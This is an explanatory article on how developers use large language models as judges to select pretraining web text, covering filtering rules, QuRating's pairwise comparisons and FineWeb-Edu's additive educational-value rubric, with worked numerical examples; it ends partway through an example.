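# Language models as judges of web text for pretraining: rubrics for knowledge density, reasoning and educational value

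## How a language model's grades become a training corpus

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it trillions of words, split into tokens (units of text, each about three quarters of an English word), and adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. This text is called the pretraining corpus, and most of it comes from web pages. Nearly everything the model learns about subjects such as chemistry or French grammar before later training comes from this corpus, so developers care a great deal about which pages go into it.

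Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web themselves. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that collects web pages and publishes them for free about once a month. Common Crawl says its archive exceeds 10 petabytes, and its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its data.

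Most crawled web text is never used to train a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a corpus that began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Rules against spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, since crawlers revisit the same sites, and exact copies alone made up 67% of the pool. The final corpus drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start. The last cut, from 9.7 to 3.15 billion, is harder than the earlier ones because developers must choose among distinct English pages that have already passed every basic check, and for that they need some score for quality.

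### Filters before judges

The oldest filters are hand-written rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists those behind C4, a corpus that Google built from a single 2019 web crawl. They delete lines that have fewer than three words or do not end in a punctuation mark, and pages that have fewer than five sentences, contain "lorem ipsum" filler or include any word on a list of obscenities. Such rules take little compute and are easy to read, but they are crude. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and tested C4's rules by training small models with and without them. The punctuation rule gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, but it also deleted around 30% of all tokens. FineWeb therefore uses a milder version,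 which drops a page only if 12% of its lines or fewer end in punctuation. Rules of this kind can filter out menus, but they do not distinguish good paragraphs from empty ones.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the model's average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of 100. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained simple models on Wikipedia in 48 languages and computed the perplexity of web pages under them, so a low value meant that a page read like Wikipedia. They then split the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity. Word representations trained on the English part with the lowest perplexity scored 77.9% on a test of analogies, against 62.0% for the part with the highest. But the highest third also contained good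 writing, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, and Wenzek and colleagues chose not to delete any pages based on the score.

A third kind of filter is a classifier that learns to tell a reference set from ordinary web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reduces the method to three choices: a high-quality dataset, a low-quality dataset and the fraction of the low-quality one to keep. OpenAI used this kind of filter for GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the positive examples were Wikipedia, books and WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to), and the negative examples were raw Common Crawl. OpenAI kept a page if a random draw exceeded one minus the page's score. Under the distribution it chose, a page scoring 0.9 survived about 42% of the time and a page scoring 0 about once in 500. Such a classifier learns any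 pattern that marks the reference set, including useless ones. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports having to delete the headings "See Also" and "References" from its encyclopedia examples because at least one of them appeared in 90% of the articles.

Classifiers like these remain in use, and the quality score in *Olmo 3* comes from one. But they measure how closely a page resembles the developers' reference set. A developer who wants pages that explain things well or contain long passages of reasoning must first find a collection of such pages.

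### The shared pipeline

A judge removes that need. The judge is an existing large language model that reads a page together with a rubric, the written instructions that say what to grade and what each grade means, and returns a grade. Developers can therefore describe the property they want in plain language. Nearly all projects of this kind then go through the same steps:

1. The developers write a rubric. Some test the wording before they spend money on it. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes a reference set of 100 texts, 50 of them Romanian pages graded by hand and 50 translated from an English corpus with their scores attached, which served to choose the judge, the prompt and even the language of the prompt.
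2. The judge grades a sample. For the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B graded 700,000 documents, drawn from each source in proportion to its size.
3. The developers train a student classifier on the grades. Typically an embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a small regression predicts the grade from those numbers.
4. The student scores the whole corpus.
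5. A rule turns scores into a selection. It may be a threshold, the lowest score at which a page stays in, or top-score selection, which takes the best pages first until the token budget is full.
6. The developers check the selection with a test run: they train a small model from scratch on it and compare that model with one trained on something else. The developers of a German model, in *From Data to Device* (2026), also trained one on the pages their student had rejected, and it did worst on German tasks.

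Every step has variations. QuRating, for instance, replaces absolute grades with pairwise comparisons, in which the judge picks the text that has more of a given property.

The simplest example involved code rather than prose. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes Python. They started with more than 35 million files of public Python code and answers from the site StackOverflow, about 35 billion tokens in all. In random samples, they found many files that would teach a learner very little, such as lists of constants, settings for buttons and windows, and fragments that made no sense without other files. They used a one-line rubric, asking GPT-4 to determine each file's "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts", and GPT-4 graded about 100,000 files. They then trained a random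 forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, to predict those grades from embeddings produced by an existing code model. The classifier selected about 6 billion tokens.

Gunasekar and colleagues tested the filter's effect with HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions. A model with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) levelled off at 12.19% when trained on the unfiltered code, even after 96,000 steps. A model of the same size trained on the filtered code reached 17.68% after 36,000 steps. phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 50.6%, but it had also trained on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5, so the comparison between the two smaller models is better evidence for the filter.

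That gain may not extend to code in general. Gunasekar and colleagues' example of high educational value is a set of short, self-contained functions, nearly the format of a HumanEval problem, while their example of low value is part of a text-editor plugin that does little except set variables. A filter that prefers the first to the second should raise HumanEval scores almost automatically. HumanEval doesn't test whether the filtered model got worse at writing plugins.

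### Why the judge reads only a sample

A student model is used because it is much faster than the judge. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a web corpus of 24 trillion tokens, reports that one graphics processor (GPU) handles 0.62 documents per second with Qwen2.5-72B as judge, 1.40 with Qwen2.5-32B, and 70.28 with a student of half a billion parameters. At those rates, the 9.7 billion deduplicated pages in *Olmo 3* would take one GPU about 500 years with the largest model, 220 years with the middle one and a little over four with the student. The student is faster partly because it is smaller, but also because its answers average 51 tokens, compared with 791 for the judge, and it needs no rubric in its prompt, since training has already fixed its task.

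The student is faster than the judge but sometimes disagrees with it. In an invented example of how developers measure this, ten pages have grades from 0 to 5, and the threshold is 3.

| Page | Judge | Student | Student's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on photosynthesis | 5 | 4 | keep |
| Encyclopedia entry on a river | 4 | 4 | keep |
| Worked algebra exercise | 4 | 3 | keep |
| Guide to pruning roses | 3 | 2 | discard |
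| Forum answer on an engine fault | 3 | 2 | discard |
| College course catalogue | 2 | 3 | keep |
| Local news item | 2 | 2 | discard |
| Product page | 1 | 1 | discard |
| Hotel review | 1 | 0 | discard |
| List of links | 0 | 1 | discard |

The student keeps four of the ten pages, or 40%, while the judge would have kept five. Precision is the fraction of the kept pages that the judge also passes. It is three of four, or 0.75, because the student kept the course catalogue, which the judge did not pass. Recall is the fraction of the judge's passes that the student keeps. It is three of five, or 0.60, because the student dropped the rose guide and the forum answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), which is 0.67.

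F1 depends on the threshold as well as the student. Lowering the threshold to 2 without changing any scores makes the judge and student both keep the first seven pages, for an F1 of 1. F1 also counts the judge's grades as correct, so a student that perfectly copied a poor judge would score 100%. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% at a threshold of 3 for the student behind FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb they selected for educational value. That figure measures how well the student copies its judge.

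Raw agreement can also overstate how well a student matches the judge. In the example, the two agree on seven decisions out of ten, but since the judge keeps half the pages and the student keeps 40%, they would agree on five by chance alone. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most possible, here (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

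### Grading clusters instead of training a student

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) uses no student model. It assumes that pages with similar embeddings deserve similar grades. The method embeds pages in chunks of at most 2,048 tokens and repeatedly merges near neighbours into a tree, with broad clusters at the top and narrow ones at the bottom. Starting from the top, the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades up to 100 random chunks from a cluster on a scale of 0 to 5, and the algorithm divides the average grade by five. If the result reaches an upper limit, the algorithm keeps the whole cluster, including chunks that no model has graded. If the result is at or below a lower limit, it discards the whole cluster. Otherwise, it splits the cluster into its smaller clusters and samples each of them in the same way.

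The evidence supports the idea reasonably well. Grades varied less within a cluster than across a random sample, and less still further down the tree. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also prove that if the procedure ends with K clusters after grading N chunks in each, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average quality of what it keeps is no more than √(ln(1.3K/δ)/N) below the upper limit. With 1,000 clusters, 100 chunks in each and δ at 0.05, that margin is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the upper limit at 0.2 when they used FineWeb-Edu's rubric, so at that size the guaranteed minimum is below zero and the case for the method has to rest on its results.

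The judge graded fewer than 10% of the chunks. That is far less grading than judging every chunk, but perhaps not less than training a student model requires. A tenth of FineWeb's 5.85 billion documents would be 585 million, and Penedo and colleagues needed grades for only 460,000 pages to train theirs.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 models at three sizes, from 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on 172 billion tokens selected from each of three corpora. Averaged over eight benchmarks, filtering improved scores by 1 to 5% in relative terms. It beat FineWeb-Edu's student at the two smaller sizes and matched it at the largest. They call that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different judges, and a better judge could explain the whole difference. C4 contains only 173 billion tokens, so unless the filtered runs repeated documents, they used nearly all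 of it, and selection can explain little of the gain there.

### Test runs and their limits

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, ranged from 24.5% to 30.2% in those runs, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Low scores like these are common in test runs because developers need many models and so keep them small, and small models cannot do much of what the benchmarks measure.

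Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters for every version of the data, usually on 28 billion tokens. Each of the two used a different random sample and a different random start. They chose benchmarks on which such models scored above chance, improved steadily during training and varied little between samples. For small models, *Olmo 3* instead measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which changes well before the model starts getting answers right. It also dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks, because models tended to swing between always giving the more common answer and always giving the less common one.

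Test runs normally use the same number of training tokens for every selection. This compares the pages fairly, but it hides a drawback of strict filtering, which is that less text remains. If a threshold cuts a corpus to a tenth of its size, a small model may never exhaust it, whereas a large one would have to train on the same pages several times.

The training settings can also affect which corpus does better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on the *DataComp-LM* corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At one learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), the original corpus did better, both in predicting unseen text and on benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the order reversed. Holding the settings fixed, as Penedo and colleagues did, may not give a fair comparison,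 because the best settings differ between corpora and a team training a full-sized model would tune them. Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate far below the usual one. Across 23 versions of training data, the rankings from such runs correlated above 0.95 with those from a billion-parameter model with tuned settings. However, these rankings were based on how well the models predicted held-out text, while most projects that use judges report exam scores.

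## QuRating: asking which of two texts is better

A judge can answer a question with two possible answers instead of giving a grade, and developers can use its confidence in one of the answers as the score. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Ask-LLM that works this way. The prompt contains one text and asks whether it has "informative signal for pre-training a large-language model". It defines an informative text as one that is well formatted, has some usable knowledge of the world and has no harmful, racist or sexist content. The judge can choose only yes or no, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes". Two texts that would both get a "yes" can therefore have different scores, such as 0.97 and 0.71.

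When a reviewer asked about graded scales, Sachdeva and colleagues replied that the models they had tried were poor at giving numerical scores directly. Borderline texts got erratic scores, and the scores bunched together, which made sampling difficult. Scales with a verbal description for each grade needed very detailed criteria to work. Sachdeva and colleagues based these observations on practical experience and had no controlled comparison.

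In 2026 Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues published a fuller version of the paper, which compares 22 ways of choosing training text. Some score the quality of each text, as Ask-LLM does. Others aim for coverage, choosing a selection that represents every kind of text in the corpus. The best coverage method, Density, turns each text into an embedding, estimates how many similar texts surround it and samples less from crowded regions. The researchers applied the methods to C4 and trained Google's T5, an older kind of model that reads a whole input before it writes an output. Every model trained on 524 billion tokens, so a model given only a tenth of C4, about 18 billion tokens, trained on each text nearly 30 times.

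A model's effective size is the size of a model that would do equally well after training on all of C4. A T5 model of 800 million parameters trained on a tenth of the corpus had an effective size of 713 million with random selection, 802 million with Density (which samples for coverage) and 1.5 billion with Ask-LLM, using Google's Gemma 7B as judge. The MMLU score rose from 40.7% with the full corpus to 42.6% with Density and 44.2% with Ask-LLM, but on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, Ask-LLM only equalled the full corpus.

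Ask-LLM has no student model, so the judge must score every text itself. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate that scoring C4 with Flan-T5-XL takes 10 accelerator-hours, against 24 for training the 800-million-parameter model. They estimate that training on the selected text could stop 44% earlier without loss of performance, for a total of 0.56 × 24 + 10, or 23.4 hours. This is about as long as training without selection, so the method saves much accelerator time only if developers reuse the scores.

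The judges also disagreed with one another. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was only 0.40 between Gemma 7B and Flan-T5-XL and −0.11 between two sizes of Flan-T5. Yet different judges' selections trained models of similar quality, which suggests that the score is more informative about a large selection than about any one page. All of the trained models were T5 models. Google used a variant of Ask-LLM for its Gemma 3 models to reweight texts rather than filter them, but Sachdeva and colleagues told reviewers that they could not release controlled comparisons.

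### Four questions instead of one

A single yes in Ask-LLM covers formatting, knowledge and harmlessness, so a developer cannot learn from the score which of them matters. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, who worked at Princeton, asked about separate properties and trained models on each. They wanted questions that apply to almost any text, depend on more than surface features, seldom produce ties and complement one another. After trying various candidates they kept four:

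- **Writing style.** Which text has the more polished and beautiful style? They found that "beautiful" favoured literary writing and "polished" favoured academic writing. They used the word "style" to put the emphasis on the writing and not the subject.
- **Facts and trivia.** Which text contains more of them, with obscure facts counting above common knowledge? People may use language models as stores of knowledge, and adding "trivia" helped the judge pick out facts about niche topics and fictional worlds.
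- **Educational value.** Which text has more, for example through clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers? The idea came from the phi-1 filter, and the examples name features that they thought would help a model learn to reason.
- **Required expertise.** Which text takes more expertise and prior knowledge to understand? Here they wanted to see how the difficulty of the training text affects the model.

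The judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, because GPT-4 would have cost too much. Each prompt contained one question, two excerpts labelled A and B, and an instruction to ignore their language, length and order. The judge had to choose one excerpt even if the two seemed equally good. Asking all four questions in one prompt gave worse answers, and so did telling the judge that it was an expert in every subject.

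To check the prompts, Wettig and colleagues collected 40 documents that were clearly high and 40 that were clearly low on each property. They then had the judge compare every high document with every low one, which made 1,600 pairs per property.

| Question | Examples of high documents | Examples of low documents | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Novels, famous speeches | Spam, restaurant reviews | 97.6% |
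| Facts and trivia | Lists of fun facts, film trivia | Plot summaries of Pixar films, poems | 91.9% |
| Educational value | Khan Academy lessons, textbooks | Reality TV transcripts, gossip | 98.2% |
| Required expertise | Technical papers, patents | Nursery rhymes, children's books | 98.5% |

Most of these contrasts are easy. Facts and trivia may have ranked lowest because a plot summary also contains many facts, though not the intended kind.

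A smaller study tested finer distinctions. The researchers ranked ten documents by writing style, from a passage of F. Scott Fitzgerald through a scientific abstract, a news article, a film review and a Reddit post down to spam and a string of random characters. GPT-3.5-turbo then judged the same documents in two ways, grading each from 1 to 10 and comparing all 45 possible pairs. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.79 for the comparisons and 0.61 for the grades. If there were no ties, the comparisons would match the human order on about 40 of the 45 pairs and the grades on about 36. The comparisons also varied less over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the grades.

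This is the main evidence in *QuRating* for comparing texts instead of grading them, and it is thin because it comes from only ten documents, one question and one judge that is now old. Wettig and colleagues note that the difference will vary with the model and the prompt. They also cite research on exam marking showing that human markers agree more often when they compare two essays than when they grade them one at a time.

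### From comparisons to ratings

To select pages from a corpus, developers need a score for each page. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, turns pairwise comparisons into scores. It gives each text a positive strength, and the probability that a text is judged better than another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a text of strength 4 beats a text of strength 1 with a probability of four in five.

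It is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, which is called the rating. If texts A and B have ratings a and b, their strengths are exp(a) and exp(b), and

P(B beats A) = exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(a − b)).

P depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding the same number to every rating does not change P. Solving for the difference gives b − a = ln(P / (1 − P)).

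Suppose a judge compares a product page, a news article and a textbook chapter for educational value. It picks the article over the product page 80% of the time, so the article's rating is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher. It picks the chapter over the article 75% of the time, which adds ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. If the product page is rated 0, the article is rated 1.39 and the chapter 2.48, and the formula predicts that the chapter will beat the product page 92% of the time. Now suppose the judge picks the chapter over the product page only 85% of the time. No three ratings can reproduce all three percentages, so the fitted ratings are the ones that make the judge's answers most probable. These are 0, 1.16 and 2.07, which imply 76%, 71% and 89% instead of the judge's 80%, 75% and 85%.

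The classical method fits one rating per text, so it cannot rate a text that no one has compared with another. Wettig and colleagues therefore trained a student model, called a QuRater, to compute the rating from the text itself. During training, the student rates the two texts of a pair separately, the formula converts the difference between the ratings into a probability, and the training adjusts the student until that probability approaches the judge's. Afterwards the student can rate any single page.

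The training data were about 250,000 pairs of texts per question. Most were random pairs from SlimPajama, a deduplicated mixture of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. In 50,000 pairs, both texts came from the same specialist source, so that the student also learned to tell one paper or program from another. Judges of this kind tend to favour a text because of its position, so the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo each pair in both orders and averaged repeated answers to get its confidence. With long documents the judge chose almost entirely by position, so they cut the excerpts to at most 512 tokens. This cost $2,820 in total.

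Wettig and colleagues then dropped every pair on which the judge chose the same text less than 75% of the time, which removed between a quarter and a third of the pairs, depending on the question. The student, a version of Llama cut down to 1.3 billion parameters, gives four ratings at once. It picked the judge's choice in over 93% of held-out pairs, which also excluded the close calls. The four ratings overlap, since the judge's answers to different questions mostly correlated at 0.45 to 0.55, with 0.29 for writing style and required expertise.

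The student model used 520 GPU hours to rate 260 billion tokens, about as many as two and a half of the test runs that followed.

### Sampling with a temperature

The obvious way to use the ratings is to keep the highest-rated pages. Wettig and colleagues also tried sampling pages with probability proportional to exp(rating / temperature), after rescaling the ratings to have a standard deviation of one. A temperature near zero selects almost only the highest-rated pages, and the selection becomes close to random as the temperature gets very high.

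Take four pages with ratings of 2, 1, 0 and −1. These are their chances of being the first page drawn at a low and a high temperature:

| Rating | exp(rating / 0.5) | Chance at 0.5 | exp(rating / 2) | Chance at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.6 | 86.5% | 2.72 | 45.5% |
| 1 | 7.39 | 11.7% | 1.65 | 27.6% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.6% | 1.00 | 16.7% |
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.61 | 10.2% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the highest-rated page is about 400 times as likely to be drawn first as the lowest-rated page. At a temperature of 2, it is about 4.5 times as likely. Sampling continues without replacement until the token budget is full.

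The formula also resembles one from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use after pretraining to steer a model toward answers that people rate highly. In theory, that method ideally multiplies the model's original probability for each text by exp(reward / temperature). A model trained on pages sampled with weights exp(rating / temperature) approaches the same form, with the rating as the reward. Choosing pages this way is therefore roughly like training on the whole corpus and then steering the model toward text the judge prefers.

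### Which question trained the best model

Wettig and colleagues used several methods to select 30 billion of the 260 billion tokens, each time keeping the original proportions of web pages, books, code and so on. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection and measured its perplexity on held-out text from the whole mixture and its average score on ten benchmarks. A model trained on a random selection had a perplexity of 8.96 and an average score of 44.9%.

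| Question | Top scores: perplexity | Top scores: benchmarks | Temperature 2: perplexity | Temperature 2: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 10.53 | 43.4% | 8.90 | 45.0% |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 | 45.8% | 8.91 | 46.2% |
| Educational value | 10.59 | 46.7% | 8.91 | 46.7% |
| Required expertise | 11.54 | 43.9% | 8.93 | 46.0% |

Selecting text for educational value worked best. At a temperature of 2, the resulting model beat the random-selection model on all ten benchmarks, and its average score nearly matched the 46.8% of a model trained on 45 billion random tokens. Educational value was also the only question with a clear advantage after instruction tuning, when GPT-4 preferred that model's answers to those of the random-selection model 57.3% of the time.

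Selecting for style at a temperature of 2 gave the lowest perplexity of the four criteria but had almost no effect on the benchmarks. Perplexity fell most on books, from 12.04 to 11.70, and none of the ten benchmarks tests literary prose. A model can thus get better at predicting text in general without getting better at exams, which matters for anyone who ranks corpora by held-out prediction. The differences in perplexity were small, however. Selecting for style lowered it by 0.06, while training on 50% more data lowered it by 0.50.

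Selecting only the highest-rated documents raised perplexity a great deal because, according to Wettig and colleagues, those documents cover too little of the range of text. Using the top scores for educational value raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 57.5% to 66.6%, but lowered it on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, from 68.6% to 66.4%. The top scores for required expertise lowered PIQA accuracy to 57.8%. With the top scores for facts and trivia, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 9.46 to 32.15, probably because the Wikipedia part of the corpus includes many languages and the ratings favoured English, even though the prompt told the judge to disregard language.

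For educational value, the average score was 46.7% whether selection took only the top-rated texts or used a temperature of 1 or 2. Temperature did change how evenly the gains were spread. It mattered more for required expertise and writing style, where taking only the top-rated texts left the model below the random baseline.

Filtering by perplexity and selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia or books both did worse than random selection. Mixing the four selections gave 45.7%, less than educational value alone, perhaps because a quarter of the mixture was selected by the ratings for style. On MMLU, the random-selection model got 25.7%, barely above guessing, and the best selection for educational value got 27.1%.

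Wettig and colleagues also changed the order of the training text while keeping its content the same. Ordering it from low to high required expertise raised the average score by 0.6 points, and the reverse order raised it by 0.5. Since both orders helped about equally, the gain is unlikely to come from starting with easy texts, although only the low-to-high order lowered perplexity.

### Whose pages survive

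Some pages about schools and universities got high ratings for educational value although their text taught nothing. Wettig and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge might fix this. To see what else the ratings favoured, they used AboutMe, a dataset of 10 million web pages containing self-descriptions, with labels for the topic, the writer's social role and the region. They selected 10% of the pages by their ratings on each question, so a group that the ratings don't favour or disfavour keeps 10% of its pages.

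At a temperature of 2, the differences were moderate. Selection for required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who call themselves "mommy", crafters or quilters. Selection for educational value kept 17% of pages by classroom teachers, 7% by drummers and 6% by bands. Selection for writing style kept 8% of pages by YouTubers and hackers, which Wettig and colleagues read as a bias against the language of the internet. It also kept more pages from Southern Europe (12%) than from Eastern Asia (8%), but for the other questions, regions differed less than roles did.

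Selecting only the top-scoring pages made the same preferences extreme. When the score was for required expertise, this kept 66% of postdoctoral fellows' pages, 1% of florists' and, to the nearest percent, none of wedding planners'.

Some of this follows from the question, since a researcher's page probably takes more expertise to read than a florist's. This is harder to defend for educational value, where pages about schooling may get higher ratings because of the error described above. All four questions disfavoured pages about online shops, as earlier studies had found with other filters, and at a temperature of 2 the QuRating selections were slightly more balanced than those from the other filters. Wettig and colleagues did not test whether training on such a selection makes a model less accurate about quilting or worse at writing in the voices that were filtered out.

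### Edu-QuRating

In September 2026, Garrod, Ince and colleagues at Fab AI, which works on AI for education, published *Edu-QuRating*, an adaptation of the method. They started with FineWeb-Edu-Fortified, a version of FineWeb-Edu with more duplicates removed. Because its pages had already passed a filter for educational value, a general question about educational value separates them poorly, so the team divided the question into six axes.

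| Axis | What the judge compares |
|---|---|
| Educational level | Prior knowledge and conceptual difficulty |
| Primary level | Suitability for ages 5 to 11 |
| Secondary level | Suitability for ages 12 to 18 |
| Factual accuracy | Correctness, precision, consistency, no unsupported claims |
| Lesson engagement | Relatable examples, interaction, an inviting tone |
| Pedagogical structure | Clear order, accessible language, fitting examples, little irrelevant detail |

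Garrod and colleagues treat the three axes of level as labels for matching texts to audiences, because a text for ten-year-olds is not better or worse than one for adults. They treat the other three as measures of quality, and they prompted the judge to assess each of these without regard to the rest.

Wettig and colleagues had to sample GPT-3.5-turbo's answers repeatedly to estimate its confidence because they could not see its probabilities. Garrod and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. This took a twentieth of the calls, and in a test on 500 samples the estimates differed from those of repeated sampling by less than 0.03 on average. The student model's error on held-out pairs fell steeply between 20,000 and 200,000 training pairs and hardly at all from there to 400,000. The final student, built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma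 3, agreed with the judge on 91.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 89.5% for the 1.3-billion-parameter Llama that QuRating had used.

The scores seem to measure something other than FineWeb-Edu's grade, since their correlations with it ranged from 0.04 for lesson engagement to 0.33 for secondary level. On about 15,800 outside teaching materials, the ratings for educational level and primary level correlated above 0.6 with the materials' labeled level. Factual accuracy is the least trustworthy axis, because the judge gets only an excerpt of up to 512 tokens and no sources to check it against, so it can catch only errors it recognizes. Preschool materials split into a high and a low group on this axis, perhaps because some were fairy tales.

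The student rated 322.25 million rows in about 2,300 GPU-hours. Garrod and colleagues then kept only rows that scored above the median on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, a much simpler rule than sampling with a temperature. This left 51.94 million rows, or 16.12%. Half the rows would have passed if the three axes were identical, and 12.5% if they were independent. The result is close to 12.5%, so a page that does well on one axis is not especially likely to do well on all three.

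The test runs used models of about a billion parameters, each trained on 45 billion tokens. Mathematical text made up 10% of every corpus and Python code 20%, and only the remaining 70% differed. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 38.1% when that 70% came from FineWeb-Edu and 39.0% when it came from the pages above the three medians. For a third corpus, the researchers accidentally set the threshold higher for pedagogical structure (the 70th percentile) and lower for accuracy and engagement (the 42nd and 34th), and the model trained on those pages reached 39.6%. Replacing half of those pages with general web text from *DataComp-LM* gave the same average, with better results on common-sense tests and worse ones on school subjects.

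Most of the gain came from ARC and HellaSwag, which rose by three to five points, while scores on MMLU and its harder successor hardly moved. Garrod and colleagues trained only one model per corpus, and their error bars reflect the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, so a one-point difference between corpora could be chance. The baseline was also trained on FineWeb-Edu, while the filtered pages came from the version with more duplicates removed, and no model was trained on a random sample of that version. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing duplicates rather than from the ratings.

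## FineWeb-Edu: one scale from 0 to 5 for educational value

Garrod and colleagues drew their pages from FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face built with a simpler method than comparing pairs. Its judge graded one page at a time from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face then kept every page in FineWeb that a student model, trained on the judge's grades, graded 3 or higher.

Other companies had already filtered web pages similarly. According to Hugging Face's online report *FineWeb*, Meta had used Llama 2 to help build the quality filters for Llama 3, and Microsoft described the web pages behind Phi-3 as filtered by "educational level". Neither company published its filter, but Hugging Face published the corpus, the prompt, the judge's grades and the student model, all of which other developers have since reused.

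### A scale that adds points

The prompt's format comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which a chatbot grades its own answers so that it can learn from the better ones. The judge can award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, for a total of up to five. The paper compared this additive prompt with an older one that described five categories of quality and had the judge pick one. The additive prompt put pairs of answers in the same order as human raters did 65.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the older prompt.

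The second figure is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that many of the misses were ties, where the judge gave both answers the same grade. Yuan and colleagues noticed that many answers got a 4 even with the additive prompt. The additive scale may have done better mainly because it spread the grades out. That helps with web pages too, since a threshold cannot separate pages that have the same grade. But the experiment tested only one judge, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on chatbot answers.

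Penedo and colleagues tried several formats on web pages and also found that the additive one worked best, though they didn't publish measurements of the difference. They argue that it lets the judge consider each criterion in turn and build up the grade, whereas a single rating makes the judge match the page to a ready-made category.

### What each point requires

The prompt contains an extract from a web page and tells the judge to consider how useful the page would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". In paraphrase, the five points are:

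1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertisements or other irrelevant text surround it.
2. It deals with part of a school subject but fits educational standards only loosely. The treatment may be superficial, badly organised or mixed with unrelated material.
3. It is suitable for teaching and introduces important ideas from a school curriculum. It is coherent, like the start of a textbook chapter or a basic tutorial, but it may leave things out or cover ideas that are too hard for grade school.
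4. It is very useful for teaching at grade-school level or below and clearly written throughout. It resembles a full textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises and solutions, and has little irrelevant text and no ideas that are too advanced.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school. It reasons in detail, reads easily and gives thorough insight, and nothing in it is "non-educational or complex".

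The judge then justifies the total in up to 100 words and states it.

The rubric adds up points for criteria that overlap. Each description mostly includes the one before it, but the second describes a page with faults, so an excellent lesson would not match it. The scale works only if the judge treats the descriptions as ordered levels and gives the score for the highest one that fits the page.

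Advanced pages lose the most under this wording. A page with ideas beyond grade school cannot earn the fourth point, and the fifth excludes complex content, so even an excellent university lecture should get no more than 3. Penedo and colleagues deliberately emphasised school-level knowledge to keep the judge from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, which are full of specialist knowledge but explain almost none of it.

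The intended level is unclear. In American usage "grade school" means much the same as primary school, but Penedo and colleagues say they aimed for grade school and middle school. The scores seem to favor material for even older students. Together, the six axes of Garrod and colleagues explained 23% of the variation in the FineWeb-Edu score, but only 14% without the axis for ages 12 to 18. These figures come only from pages that had passed the threshold, so they probably understate how closely the two sets of scores agree across the whole web.

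None of the five points depends on whether the page is correct. A clear, well-organised lesson teaching that the Sun orbits the Earth could earn most of them, unless the judge marked it down on insight because of the error.

Two invented extracts show how the points work. The first could come from a science site for children:

> Wet clothes dry on a line because the water in them evaporates, or turns into a gas. Water particles are always moving, and the fastest ones at the surface escape into the air. Heat speeds the particles up, so clothes dry sooner on a warm day. If you pour the same amount of water into a saucer and a tall glass, which dries first? The saucer does, because more of its water touches the air.

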